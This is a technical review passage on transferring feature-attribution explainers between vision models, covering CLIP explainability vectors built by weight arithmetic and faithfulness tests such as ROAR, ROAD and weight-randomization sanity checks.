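A developer can multiply this vector by a scaling factor and add it to any model with the same architecture. Ilharco and colleagues tried this with CLIP, which is pretrained to match images with text. Adding the vectors of two image tasks to one CLIP model preserved an average of 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models. Subtracting a task's vector from a large CLIP model lowered average accuracy on that task from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Subtracting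 a random vector of the same size lowered average task accuracy only to 60.9%, so the effect depends on the vector's direction.

Task vectors can also form analogies. To classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews without labeled Yelp examples, Ilharco and colleagues took the sentiment vector from Amazon reviews, added a vector learned from unlabeled Yelp text, and subtracted one learned from unlabeled Amazon text. A mid-sized language model reached 93.0% accuracy this way, compared with 92.3% after training on Amazon sentiment alone and 93.4% after training on labeled Yelp reviews.

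Such sums are not guaranteed to work. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) identifies a necessary condition called weight disentanglement, in which different directions in weight space control different tasks independently. If one weight affected only the class scores and another only the attribution maps, a developer could change the maps without changing the predictions. Real networks share most of their weights between tasks, so they meet the condition only approximately. According to *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025), current ways of combining task vectors do not realize the technique's full potential.

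### One text head for classes and patches

Adding weights requires both models to have the same list of weights, and the lists would differ if each task had its own new head. CLIP instead builds its head from text. For each class, a text encoder turns a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" into a vector, and the classifier chooses the class whose vector best matches the image's. A new task needs only new class names, and the head stays frozen during fine-tuning.

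Yoshikawa and colleagues apply this head to every patch as well. With $W$ the matrix of text vectors, $u_{\text{cls}}$ the final vector of the class token and $u_m$ that of patch $m$, the model outputs

$$\ell = W^\top u_{\text{cls}}, \qquad \tilde\phi_m = W^\top u_m.$$

The first product gives the class logits. The second gives patch $m$'s attribution for every class, so a patch scores highly for "dog" if its vector matches the text vector for "dog". Both outputs come from one forward pass. The main experiments use ViT-B/32, which has 49 patches.

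An ordinary CLIP classifier can produce these patch scores, but they make poor explanations. The class logits depend only on the class token's final vector, so classification training never directly corrects the patches' final vectors, which need separate training.

### Computing and adding the vector

The training data consist of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, each with a reference map $\phi$. Yoshikawa and colleagues computed these maps by running Kernel SHAP with 500 masks per image on a CLIP classifier fine-tuned on ImageNet. The training loss combines the usual classification loss with the squared error of the map for the true class $y$:

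$$\mathcal{L}_\alpha = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl\|\tilde\phi_{y}-\phi\bigr\|_2^2.$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives an ordinary classifier, and setting it to 0 gives a pure explainer. Yoshikawa and colleagues trained one model with $\alpha = 0.8$, which yields weights $\theta^S_\star$, and another from the same starting point with classification alone, which yields $\theta^S$. The explainability vector is the difference between them, and the edited target model is the fine-tuned target model $\theta^T$ plus a multiple of that vector:

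$$\tau_\star = \theta^S_\star - \theta^S, \qquad \tilde\theta^T = \theta^T + \lambda\tau_\star.$$

They used $\lambda = 0.7$ for every target.

Suppose a model has only two weights, both starting at 1. Training on ImageNet's classes moves them to (3, 1), and training on classes and maps together moves them to (3.2, 2). The explainability vector is the second result minus the first, (0.2, 1). Adding 0.7 times this vector to a traffic-sign classifier with weights (1, 0.5) gives (1.14, 1.2).

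Subtracting $\theta^S$ removes most of what the model learned about ImageNet's classes. When Yoshikawa and colleagues subtracted the pretrained weights instead, the resulting vector was 2.5 times as long as the explainability vector. The maps were about as good, but accuracy was 3.9 points lower on average and 19.6 points lower on Cars. Shrinking the longer vector to the explainability vector's length restored the accuracy but removed 47% to 64% of the improvement in the maps, depending on the score.

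A short derivation describes the vector more precisely. If the two ImageNet models are close together,

$$\tau_\star \approx -\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,H^{-1}g,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the explanation loss and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the classification loss, both at $\theta^S$. The vector therefore points toward better maps but avoids directions in which classification is sensitive. On the target, with $H_T$ the corresponding matrix, the classification loss rises by about

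$$\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\,\tau_\star^\top H_T\,\tau_\star.$$

The derivation explains why accuracy can fall, but not why the maps should improve on a new task, because $g$ comes only from ImageNet. It also assumes a small change, but on the three targets where Yoshikawa and colleagues measured the added vector, it was 2.4 to 3.0 times as long as the change from fine-tuning on the target.

### The edited model is a different classifier

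Unlike a strictly post-hoc method, this one changes the target model's weights, so the model's predictions may change too, and the maps explain the edited model. Accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2% on Cars, rose from 89.5% to 90.0% on MNIST, and changed by less than one point on the eight other datasets with individual results.

Two models with similar accuracy can make different predictions, and Yoshikawa and colleagues don't report how many predictions changed after the edit. An explanation of the edited model may therefore not tell a company why its deployed model rejected a particular image. Yoshikawa and colleagues recommend an external method such as Kernel SHAP when certification or compliance rules forbid changes to the model.

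### Agreement with reference maps

Yoshikawa and colleagues tested the edit on nine of the ten datasets from the re-evaluation of TVE, plus SUN397, a dataset of scenes. For each dataset, they fine-tuned CLIP on the labels, used Kernel SHAP to compute reference maps for the resulting classifier, and compared these with the edited model's maps. The edit did not use any target maps.

They compared the maps using Kendall's rank correlation and IoU. Kendall's rank correlation compares the order of every pair of patches and falls to −1 for reversed rankings. IoU@10 takes the ten highest-ranked patches in each map and divides the number in both lists by the number in either. Two random choices of ten patches out of 49 score about 0.12 on average. IoU@1 does the same for the top patch alone.

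| Model | Accuracy | Rank correlation | IoU@1 | IoU@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 0.475 | −0.095 | 0.012 | 0.090 |
| Trained on ImageNet classes and maps | 0.353 | 0.197 | 0.106 | 0.261 |
| Fine-tuned on target, before editing | 0.890 | −0.145 | 0.009 | 0.076 |
| Fine-tuned on target, after editing | 0.886 | 0.200 | 0.133 | 0.279 |
| Trained on target classes and maps | 0.909 | 0.242 | 0.248 | 0.328 |
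| Random map | – | 0 | 0.020 | 0.12 |

Editing lowers accuracy by 0.4 points and raises the rank correlation from −0.145 to 0.200, not far below the 0.242 of models trained on the target's own maps. The agreement is still modest, since a rank correlation of 0.200 means that 60% of patch pairs are in the same order as in the reference map. An IoU@10 of 0.279 corresponds to between four and five shared patches out of ten, compared with two expected by chance. Training on target maps is almost twice as good as editing at identifying the single most important patch.

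The improvement looks larger than it is because the unedited maps are worse than random. Reversing the ranking in each map would change the rank correlation from −0.145 to +0.145 without any training or change to the classifier. That is almost three quarters of the edited model's score. Yoshikawa and colleagues don't include reversed maps as a baseline.

Much of the transfer also happens without any weight arithmetic. When given the new datasets' class names, the model trained on ImageNet's classes and maps has a rank correlation of 0.197 on those datasets, and none of its three map scores in the table differs significantly from the edited model's. However, its classification accuracy on these tasks is only 0.353. The edit's main benefit is a single network that both classifies well and produces useful maps.

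Using a separate explainer also preserves accuracy, because it leaves the target classifier unchanged. Yoshikawa and colleagues trained one on ImageNet with $\alpha = 0$ and gave it the new class names. Like FastSHAP, it is an amortized explainer, but its text head accepts classes that weren't in its training data. It reached a rank correlation of 0.177 and an IoU@10 of 0.247, slightly below the edited model. On the unedited classifiers, its maps beat random ones in 38 of 40 faithfulness comparisons. It adds 87.8 million parameters and a second forward pass. The explainer scored almost as well as the edited model without any information about the target classifiers, which suggests that most of the edited model's agreement with the reference maps reflects evidence that many classifiers share.

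The reference maps are noisy. When Yoshikawa and colleagues ran Kernel SHAP again on the same classifier with 500 new masks, the new maps had an IoU@10 of only 0.211 with the reference maps. A run with 1,000 masks reached 0.233, still below the edited model's 0.279. Training on many noisy maps can average out their random errors, as in *Stochastic Amortization*, so the edited model may well be closer to the true Shapley values than a single Kernel SHAP run. But a map can also score well by capturing what most reference maps have in common. Kernel SHAP scored higher than the edited model on IoU@1 from about 300 masks.

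The method can also transfer explanations other than Shapley values. For a larger CLIP model with 256 patches, Yoshikawa and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps as the reference. Editing raised the rank correlation from −0.069 to 0.117, compared with 0.123 for training on the target's maps, while accuracy fell from 0.940 to 0.928. The edit can therefore pass on the style of map it was trained on, but the result can be no more trustworthy than Grad-CAM.

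### Faithfulness to the edited model

Yoshikawa and colleagues masked patches and measured the edited classifier's class probability, because agreement with the unedited classifier's maps doesn't show what the edited classifier depends on. They used up to 500 correctly classified images per dataset and replaced SUN397 with CIFAR-10. The table averages their scores over the ten datasets.

| Map | Fidelity+ (higher is better) | Fidelity− (lower) | Insertion (higher) | Deletion (lower) |
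|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited model's own map | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Kernel SHAP on the edited model | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Kernel SHAP on the unedited model | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Random map | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.57 |

The edited model's own maps matched or beat Kernel SHAP in 36 of the 40 comparisons (ten datasets with four scores each) and beat random maps in all 40. This is good evidence that the highlighted patches affect the edited model's predictions. Beating Kernel SHAP is less impressive, because its maps are very noisy with 500 masks.

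Kernel SHAP maps made for the unedited classifier explain the edited classifier about as well as maps made directly for it, so the scores don't show that the maps capture anything specific to the edited classifier. The two classifiers probably depend on similar patches, though noise in both sets of maps could hide moderate differences.

Averages over classes can also hide failures. In an earlier run, Yoshikawa and colleagues used the first 500 test images of each dataset instead of a sample balanced across classes. For the satellite images of EuroSAT, those 500 images covered only two of the ten classes, and the maps did worse than random ones on all four scores. They switched to balanced samples for this reason, which makes the overall result more representative. But the earlier run suggests that the maps for at least one of those two classes are worse than random.

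### Controls and the shuffled maps

To find out which part of the vector matters, Yoshikawa and colleagues added other vectors in its place.

| Added vector | Accuracy | Rank correlation | IoU@1 | IoU@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability vector | 0.911 | 0.204 | 0.132 | 0.281 |
| None | 0.914 | −0.147 | 0.009 | 0.077 |
| Random, same length | 0.909 | −0.144 | 0.010 | 0.078 |
| First six layers only | 0.912 | −0.147 | 0.009 | 0.077 |
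| Last six layers only | 0.913 | 0.148 | 0.109 | 0.244 |
| From shuffled maps | 0.909 | 0.190 | 0.079 | 0.264 |

The random vector had almost no effect, so a large change to the weights isn't enough. The last six layers account for 84% of the gain in rank correlation, while the first six contribute nothing by themselves.

In the most revealing control, Yoshikawa and colleagues randomly reassigned the reference maps among the ImageNet images and trained the ImageNet model again. The vector from these shuffled maps still produced 96% of the gain in rank correlation and 92% of the gain in IoU@10, but only 57% of the gain in IoU@1. Matching each map to its image therefore matters mainly for finding the single most important patch, and most of the improvement in the overall ranking doesn't require it.

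Yoshikawa and colleagues call the part that survives shuffling a content-free attribution prior. The model may learn where important patches usually are, such as near the center. But the shuffled training may not be entirely free of content, because each image keeps its correct class label and the explanation loss applies to that class's scores. Shapley values usually sum to a positive number, so training on them can teach the model to give an image's patches positive scores for its true class, whichever map the image is paired with. The unedited scores contain useful information in reverse order, so this training might work partly by correcting their direction. Evaluating the average reference map and the reversed unedited maps would help distinguish these explanations.

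This shared component, whatever its source, makes agreement with reference maps weaker evidence of transfer. The shuffled vector's IoU@10 of 0.264 is higher than the 0.211 between two runs of Kernel SHAP on the same classifier, although the two sets of targets differ in one dataset.

### Two tasks on the same image

Wang and colleagues' three tasks couldn't show whether TVE adapts its maps to the task, but a test by Yoshikawa and colleagues can. They placed a handwritten digit and a picture of a clothing item at random positions on one canvas, fine-tuned one classifier to recognize the digit and another to recognize the clothing, and added the same ImageNet explainability vector to both.

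In the digit classifier's maps, 56.8% of the top patches (at most five per image) lay on the digit, which covered 15.2% of the grid. In the clothing classifier's maps, 91.6% lay on the clothing, which covered 22.2%. Without the vector, the shares were 1.0% and 4.6%. Both classifiers received the same images, so a preference for the center can't explain the difference between their maps.

The digit result is weaker than it first appears. Another 42.5% of the digit classifier's top patches lay on the clothing, so nearly all of them were on one of the two objects. Choosing object patches at random would put about 41% on the digit. The vector is very good at separating objects from the empty canvas, but only moderately good at finding the object the digit classifier uses. That classifier was 99% accurate on images with randomly placed clothing, so it probably doesn't depend on the clothing for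 42.5% of its most important evidence. Yoshikawa and colleagues didn't repeat this test with the shuffled vector, which would have shown how much of the adaptation depends on matching maps.

### Predicting whether a transfer will work

The benefit of the edit varies between datasets, and measuring it requires the reference maps that the method is supposed to make unnecessary. Yoshikawa and colleagues tried to predict the benefit from six quantities that don't require those maps. Three compare which attention heads (the parallel attention units in each layer) matter for classification and explanation in the models involved. The other three measure how far adding the explainability vector to the original CLIP model shifts the class token's final vector on target images.

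With ImageNet as the source, they fitted a linear regression on nine targets and predicted the improvement on the tenth, repeating this for each target. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement was 0.92 for the squared error of the maps, 0.85 for IoU@10 and 0.82 for rank correlation, but only 0.33 for IoU@1. Each figure is the better result from two regression methods and is based on ten points. A permutation test that repeated the choice of method gave p = 0.006 for the squared error, so that result is unlikely to be due to chance.

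The prediction failed when the source changed. In another experiment, Yoshikawa and colleagues used eight smaller datasets as both sources and targets, giving 56 pairs. The error of the maps fell in every pair, and 55 pairs kept at least 90% of the target's accuracy. The exception, a vector from handwritten digits added to a classifier of car models, kept 79%. With SUN397 as the source, the average reduction in squared error was 18 times as large as with EuroSAT, and the choice of source accounted for 55% of the variation.

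The six quantities couldn't predict these differences between sources. Their predictions were nearly useless until the regression included a separate constant for each source, which raised the correlations to between 0.51 and 0.66. Estimating that constant requires testing the source first. When Yoshikawa and colleagues left out each source in turn, none of 40 versions of the predictor met their criteria, even though some used information from the target's own explainability vector, which requires target maps. Another version included the similarity between the source and target task vectors, which the 2025 preprint had found to be moderately correlated with map quality.

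A developer who has the ImageNet vector can therefore get a rough idea of which new tasks it will suit, but can't use this method to choose between untested sources. Results from the 56 pairs suggest starting with a large, varied dataset.

### Requirements and costs

The source and target models must come from the same pretrained checkpoint. Two checkpoints with the same architecture can store similar features in different positions, in which case the vector would change the wrong weights. The target's developer must also have kept the text head frozen during fine-tuning. This excludes most classifiers with a conventional trained head, including those that TVE explains. Yoshikawa and colleagues have not extended the method to convolutional networks or to vision transformers pretrained without text.

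Creating the ImageNet vector took about 100 GPU-hours, of which Kernel SHAP accounted for 91. The same amount of compute would explain 1.41 million images directly with Kernel SHAP at 500 masks each. A provider has to create the vector only once per checkpoint and can then publish it. The edited model produces both the prediction and the attribution map in about 0.39 milliseconds per image when it processes images in batches.

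The paper is inconsistent about which checkpoint the vector came from. It gives OpenAI's original CLIP weights in the description of the experiments, but weights pretrained on DataComp-1B, a different dataset, in the reproducibility checklist. Anyone who reuses the vector needs to know which is correct. The two have the same architecture, so adding the vector to the wrong one would not produce an error.

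## Testing whether a transferred map is faithful to the new model

Transferred explainers often score well on a new model, but a good deletion or insertion score is not enough to show that a map describes that particular model. Most accurate classifiers of the same photographs depend on the main object, so masking the top patches of any map that covers the object will lower the class probability, whichever model the map came from. TVE, for example, kept about two thirds of its advantage over a random ranking when a generic head replaced the task's own head.

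### One map for two models

Some transferred maps must be wrong, and a short argument gives a minimum for the error. Suppose an explainer receives the same inputs for models A and B, so it returns the same map $m$ for both. Let $\phi_A$ and $\phi_B$ be the correct maps for one image and class. The triangle inequality gives

$$\|m-\phi_A\|_1+\|m-\phi_B\|_1 \;\ge\; \|\phi_A-\phi_B\|_1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences over all patches. The two errors together are at least as large as the distance between the correct maps.

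An image with two patches might have correct maps of (0.8, 0.1) for model A and (0.1, 0.8) for model B. An explainer that lacks information about the model returns the same map for both. The correct maps differ by 0.7 on each patch, so the absolute errors on the two models total at least 1.4, and the error on at least one model is 0.7 or more. Returning A's map gives an error of 0 on A and 1.4 on B. Returning (0.45, 0.45) gives an error of 0.7 on each model and ranks neither patch first. A larger explainer or longer training can't bring the total below 1.4, because the explainer would still return one map for both models.

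Whether this limit applies depends on what the explainer receives when the model changes.

| Explainer | What it receives from the new model | Where the limit applies |
|---|---|---|
| AHA without refinement; FastSHAP and ViT Shapley before normalization | Nothing | Any two models with the same classes |
| TVE | The head | Two backbones with the same head |
| AHA with refinement | Gradients from masked images | No guaranteed error |
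| Explainability vector | All of the target model's weights | No guaranteed error |

A method can receive this information and still make little use of it, so the last two rows don't promise a faithful map.

Scores based on rankings can miss the error. If the correct maps are (0.8, 0.1) for A and (0.5, 0.4) for B, their L1 distance is 0.6, but both rank the first patch higher. A's map therefore gets the best possible deletion and insertion scores on B, even though it shows the second patch as nearly irrelevant and B depends on it heavily. Conversely, the maps (0.46, 0.44) and (0.44, 0.46) are only 0.04 apart but rank the patches in opposite orders. A test therefore needs both a ranking-based score and one that depends on magnitudes, such as MAS.

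Averaging over images also hides the error. Suppose A and B have identical correct maps on 950 of 1,000 images and maps that are 1.4 apart on the other 50. The minimum sum of the two errors, averaged over all images, is then only 0.07. A borrowed explainer could therefore look almost perfect on average while failing on those 50 images.

### What masking does to the scores

Deletion and insertion tests run the classifier on pictures unlike those in its training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect on ResNet-50 by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean color. The accuracy of a model trained on unaltered photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but networks trained from scratch on the altered ones reached 63.5%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of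 the information about the class, and the first model failed mainly because they looked unlike its training data.

Models differ in how much their predictions change when patches are grayed out, which complicates comparing an old model with a new one. If model B loses its prediction whenever 20 patches turn gray, every map gets a low deletion score on B, even a random one. A lower, and therefore better, deletion score on B than on A would then not be evidence of a better map. Comparing each map with a random map on the same model removes part of this effect.

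The choice of reference image can even reverse the order of two methods. Schinagl and colleagues suppressed the low-scored areas of each image and measured how far the predicted class's probability fell on ViT-B/16, where a smaller drop is better. With a black reference image, the probability fell by an average of 14.2% for TIS and 17.2% for ViT-CX. With the mean color, ViT-CX did better, at 10.8% against 11.5% for TIS. With a blurred image, TIS did better again, at 8.0% against 9.7%.

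Maps produced by optimizing the model's output need a further check. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) tested whether optimized attributions could make a classifier predict the chosen class from a completely black input. On DeiT-Small, unconstrained attributions did so in 99.5% of cases, and constrained ones in 0.1%. The unconstrained attributions had supplied evidence for the class instead of locating it in the image. Those attributions had three color channels. An AHA map has one value per pixel and can't add color, but refinement could still favor masks whose outlines influence the classifier. A developer can check for this by applying a refined mask to a picture of something else and seeing whether the class probability rises.

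The shape of a mask can also reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) describes a task in which a classifier must decide whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so masking the map's highest-scoring pixels leaves a gap on the left for one class and on the right for the other. A classifier that has learned to use the gaps stays accurate, so the good map gets a bad score. The problem is greatest when the test retrains the classifier on masked images, because a fixed classifier has not been trained to use the gaps.

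Dropping the hidden tokens, as TIS does, avoids having to choose a filler on a plain vision transformer. But Swin-Base needs a complete grid of tokens for its attention windows and its three merging steps, each of which combines blocks of four tokens, so any token missing from a block has to be replaced with a filler. Removing only blocks that stay together through all three merges would avoid this, but Swin-Base starts with 4-pixel patches, so these blocks are 32 pixels wide and the test could rank only 49 regions.

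A test that drops tokens on ViT-Base but paints gray squares on Swin-Base changes both the model and the method of hiding patches. Using gray squares on both gives them identical images, but the squares may disrupt one model more than the other. This makes raw scores hard to compare across architectures. The difference in score between two maps on the same model is safer to compare, although the ranking of methods also changed with the architecture in the August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues.

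### ROAR: retraining on masked images

Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR (remove and retrain) to address the problem that images with pixels removed are unlike those a network was trained on. For each attribution method, they ranked the pixels of every training and test image by estimated importance and replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the mean color. They then trained new networks from random weights on the modified images and measured their accuracy. Because these networks were trained on images with missing pixels, a large drop in accuracy suggests that those pixels carried information about the class.

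An artificial dataset shows the benefit of retraining the model after removing features. Each example has 16 features, only four of them informative, and the worst possible ranking puts those four last. Removing features in this order without retraining quickly lowered accuracy, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones remained.

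On ImageNet and two other photograph collections, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (which discards negative signals) did worse than random removal. They also did no better than a Sobel filter, which marks edges without using the model. VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients did far better than random. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each of 540 modified datasets, about 2,700 training runs, which is too many for most developers to use ROAR routinely.

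ROAR's main weakness as a test of transfer is that it evaluates maps on retrained networks, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge are not the model the maps explain. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. If a borrowed explainer returns the same maps for A and B, ROAR removes the same pixels in both cases and trains equivalent networks, so the score can't show whether the maps describe A, B or neither.

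*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives an example in which a map with no information about the model gets a better ROAR score than an informative one. An image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and the label equals the first pixel. The informative map marks the pixel that the explanation identifies as important to the model, which is the first pixel half the time and the second otherwise. Removing the marked pixel leaves the label readable in some cases, and the best possible retrained classifier is 75% accurate. The other map always marks the first pixel, regardless of the model. Removing that pixel always destroys the label, so accuracy falls to 50% and the map gets a better ROAR score. A transferred explainer that has learned which parts of an image usually matter could improve its score in the same way.

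### ROAD and the preference for blurry maps

Retraining creates another problem, which Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, pointed out: the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as cues. Rong and colleagues separate this effect from the one that the test is meant to measure. With $x'$ the masked image, $M$ the mask, $C$ the class and $I$ the mutual information, they write

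$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x').$$

The first term on the right is the information in the visible pixels, which the test should measure. The second is the information about the class in the mask alone. The third offsets the second if the masked image doesn't reveal where the mask was. A uniform filler in a reserved color makes the mask easy to reconstruct, so the third term is zero and all the class information in the mask counts toward the score.

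ROAD (remove and debias) therefore uses a filler that is hard to detect. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its neighbors, solving for all the missing pixels together, and adds a little noise. Rong and colleagues found that this filler made the ranking of methods more consistent between removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first. They could also skip retraining without significantly changing the results, which cut computation by up to 99%.

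ROAD is much better suited to transfer than ROAR because it skips retraining and so tests the target model itself. Schinagl and colleagues ran ROAD on their native explainer but didn't report it for the swapped ones. Large gaps are still a problem because, when whole 32-pixel patches are missing, averaging distant neighbors produces a smooth blotch of a kind that is rare in a classifier's training images.

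ROAR and ROAD both tend to favor blurry maps. Song and colleagues blurred the maps from several attribution methods and repeated the tests on three datasets. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. One reason is the shape of the masks. On bird photographs, a retrained network reached 71% accuracy with half of the image removed as scattered random pixels, but 28% with half removed as one random rectangle. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had earlier reported that smoothing one method's maps brought its ROAR result on CIFAR-10 level with Grad-CAM's.

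Song and colleagues conclude that a better score doesn't by itself show that a map carries more information about the model. Their proof relies on the fact that blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information the map lacks. But a blurred map may still be closer to the correct one, since averaging neighboring values cancels some of their random errors. The result is a reason to give all maps the same resolution and smoothness before comparing them. This matters for TVE, whose overlapping neighborhoods blur its maps, and for any comparison between AHA's pixel scores and a method that scores whole patches. Song and colleagues used convolutional networks, so the size of the effect on vision transformers is unknown.

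### Randomizing the model's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that replaces the target model's trained weights with random ones and checks whether the map changes, without masking anything. One version randomizes the weights layer by layer from the output toward the input, and another randomizes a single layer while the others keep their trained weights. For a linear model $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1,w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the map. An edge detector's outlines may look convincing, but it returns the same map for any weights.

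According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the test showed that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, don't depend on the model's weights. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels and checked whether the maps differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels. They measured similarity by rank correlation and two measures of image structure.

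*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to HiT, a vision transformer designed to be interpretable. Similarity was low after randomization, which shows only that the map depends on the weights. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but that inference is too strong, because a method that turned the weights into random noise would also pass.

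Other experiments raise doubts about the test. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), the outcome depended on how the weights were randomized, and for Integrated Gradients the rank correlation fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was random. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result also depends on the images, since maps from a trained and a random network may both highlight the object when a picture contains only one. The paper therefore put two objects in each picture and trained one model to recognize the first and another to recognize the second. On these pictures, plain and guided backpropagation both passed, although the original test had favored plain backpropagation.

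Many learned explainers receive only the image and the class, so randomizing the target model doesn't change their maps, and they are certain to fail the randomization test. A native ViT Shapley explainer also fails, even when its maps describe the trained model well, so a failure doesn't show that an explainer's current maps are wrong. To test the whole method, a developer would have to train a second explainer on the randomized model.

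With TVE, randomizing the head changes the map but randomizing the backbone does not, because the explainer still predicts the old backbone's feature vectors. Refined AHA maps and maps from an edited classifier would both change. A random network is an extreme case, and developers usually transfer an explainer to another trained model, so a more relevant test is to replace the target with a model trained for a different task on the same images.

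### Agreement with reference maps

Testing whether a transferred map is faithful requires running the target model on altered images. Agreement with a reference map, usually one computed for the target model with Kernel SHAP, shows only that the explainer can imitate the reference method. If that method is poor, a transferred map that closely agrees with it will reproduce its errors.

A faithful map can also disagree with the reference. If either of a dog's ears is enough for the prediction, their Shapley values are almost equal, so small errors determine which ear the reference ranks first. A map that ranks them in the opposite order has a lower rank correlation with the reference, though the two maps would get almost the same deletion and insertion scores.

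Noise in the reference limits how well even a perfect map can agree with it. If two independent runs of the reference method have a correlation of $r$, and their errors are equally large and unrelated to the correct values, a perfect map has a correlation of $\sqrt{r}$ with either run. With $r = 0.49$, the limit is 0.70. An explainer can therefore agree with a reference run more closely than a second run does, as the edited classifiers of Yoshikawa and colleagues did. Reporting $r$ next to the explainer's correlation makes such results easier to interpret.

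The reference maps must also come from the model being explained. Agreement with maps from the old model A measures how well the explainer reproduces A's maps, not how faithful it is to the new model. If a method edits the weights, using maps from the unedited classifier as the reference has the same problem.

### A protocol for a borrowed explainer

To test an explainer transferred from model A to model B, a developer should first score its maps on B, for the class that B predicts. The scores should include deletion and insertion with at least two reference images, ROAD, and a measure that depends on attribution magnitudes. All maps need the same grid and smoothing. Good scores on B can have several explanations, which the developer can test by scoring other maps on B in the same way.

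| Other map | Result for the transferred map | What this rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | Clearly better | An arbitrary ranking | Any map that covers the object would do |
| Average or center-weighted map | Clearly better | A score due to typical position alone | The map follows the object in each image but ignores the model |
| Map made for another model | Clearly better | A score due only to evidence that both models share | Both maps are far from correct |
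| Native explainer for B | About equal | A large loss from the transfer | Both explainers are weak |

The average map should come from native maps of images outside the test set. It can be a strong baseline, since an explainability vector trained on shuffled maps gave most of the benefit of a properly trained one.

The best choice of a map made for another model depends on the method. An unrefined AHA map is already a map for A, so the developer needs to compare it with a map for a third model. If a method uses information about B, the developer can make the comparison map by withholding that information and keeping everything else the same. For Wang and colleagues' TVE, this means using another task's head, and for refined AHA it means using the map from before refinement.

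The native explainer needs as much training as the borrowed one had, or the comparison will favor the transfer. The transfer was meant to avoid this training, so training a native explainer makes sense only for a sample of the models a developer wants to cover. With TVE, the developer can instead compare against maps made from the exact feature vectors. This takes 196,000 runs of the backbone for 500 images and requires no training.

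If explainers exist for both models, swapping them in both directions gives a better estimate of how specific they are. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score on model $i$ of the explainer made for model $j$, with higher scores being better. The average advantage of the native explainer is

$$\Delta = \tfrac12\bigl[(s_{AA}-s_{AB})+(s_{BB}-s_{BA})\bigr].$$

If A's explainer is better than B's by the same amount on both models, the advantage raises one difference and lowers the other, so it cancels out. In Schinagl and colleagues' swap of ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, $\Delta$ calculated from the differences between insertion and deletion is 0.05 for AHA and 0.12 for MDA. MDA's figure may include the benefit of matching the target's patch grid, which the formula can't remove.

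The next step is to report separately the images on which the models disagree. Different predictions are the obvious sign, but two models can also predict the same class for different reasons. Their responses to masking reveal this:

$$d(x)=\operatorname{mean}_S\,\bigl|v_A(S)-v_B(S)\bigr|,$$

where $v_A(S)$ and $v_B(S)$ are the two models' probabilities for the same class when only the patches in $S$ are visible. With 32 random masks per image, calculating $d$ for 1,000 images takes 64,000 runs. The developer can then compare the tenth of the images with the largest $d$ with the rest. If the transferred map matches the native one on most images but falls behind on that tenth, it mainly shows what A and B have in common. The masks used to select images should not be used again for scoring, since chance differences would then count twice.

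Every comparison should use paired differences, meaning the score of one map minus the score of the other on the same image. Some images are easy for every explainer and others are hard, and this variation cancels in the difference. Suppose the scores of two explainers each have a standard deviation of 0.16 across 1,000 images and a correlation of 0.9. With pairing, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.002, so a difference of 0.01 would be clear. Without pairing, the standard error is 0.007, and the same difference could easily be due to chance.

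*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) uses such a paired test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive or the negative ones dominate. Its method, BiCAM, beat the other methods at p < 0.001. On ImageNet, though, its faithfulness score was only slightly higher than the next best (0.382 against 0.369), and it was slightly worse at finding the most important patches (0.165 against 0.161, where lower is better). With many images, a small and mixed advantage can be highly statistically significant, so the typical difference and the share of images that improved are more useful than the p-value. A paired test also covers only variation between images. Training the explainer from several random starts shows whether the result depends on a lucky run.

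The last step is to plant a cue that B uses and A does not, as Schinagl and colleagues did with a white circle on images of sunglasses. The developer fine-tunes B on images in which the circle appears only with one class, at random positions so that the explainer can't find it just by favoring the center. Removing the circle should lower B's probability for the class, and adding it to other images should raise it. Otherwise B hasn't learned the cue, and the test can't show whether the explainer is faithful to B.

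Adding a decoy makes the result easier to interpret. If a white square appears equally often with every class, it doesn't help B predict the class. A faithful explainer should therefore highlight the circle only for B and the square for neither model. An explainer that highlights the circle for both models, or highlights the square as well, may be responding to unusual shapes. The score is the share of images in which the top-ranked patch covers the circle. If the circle fits inside one of 196 patches, a random map ranks that patch first in about 0.5% of images.

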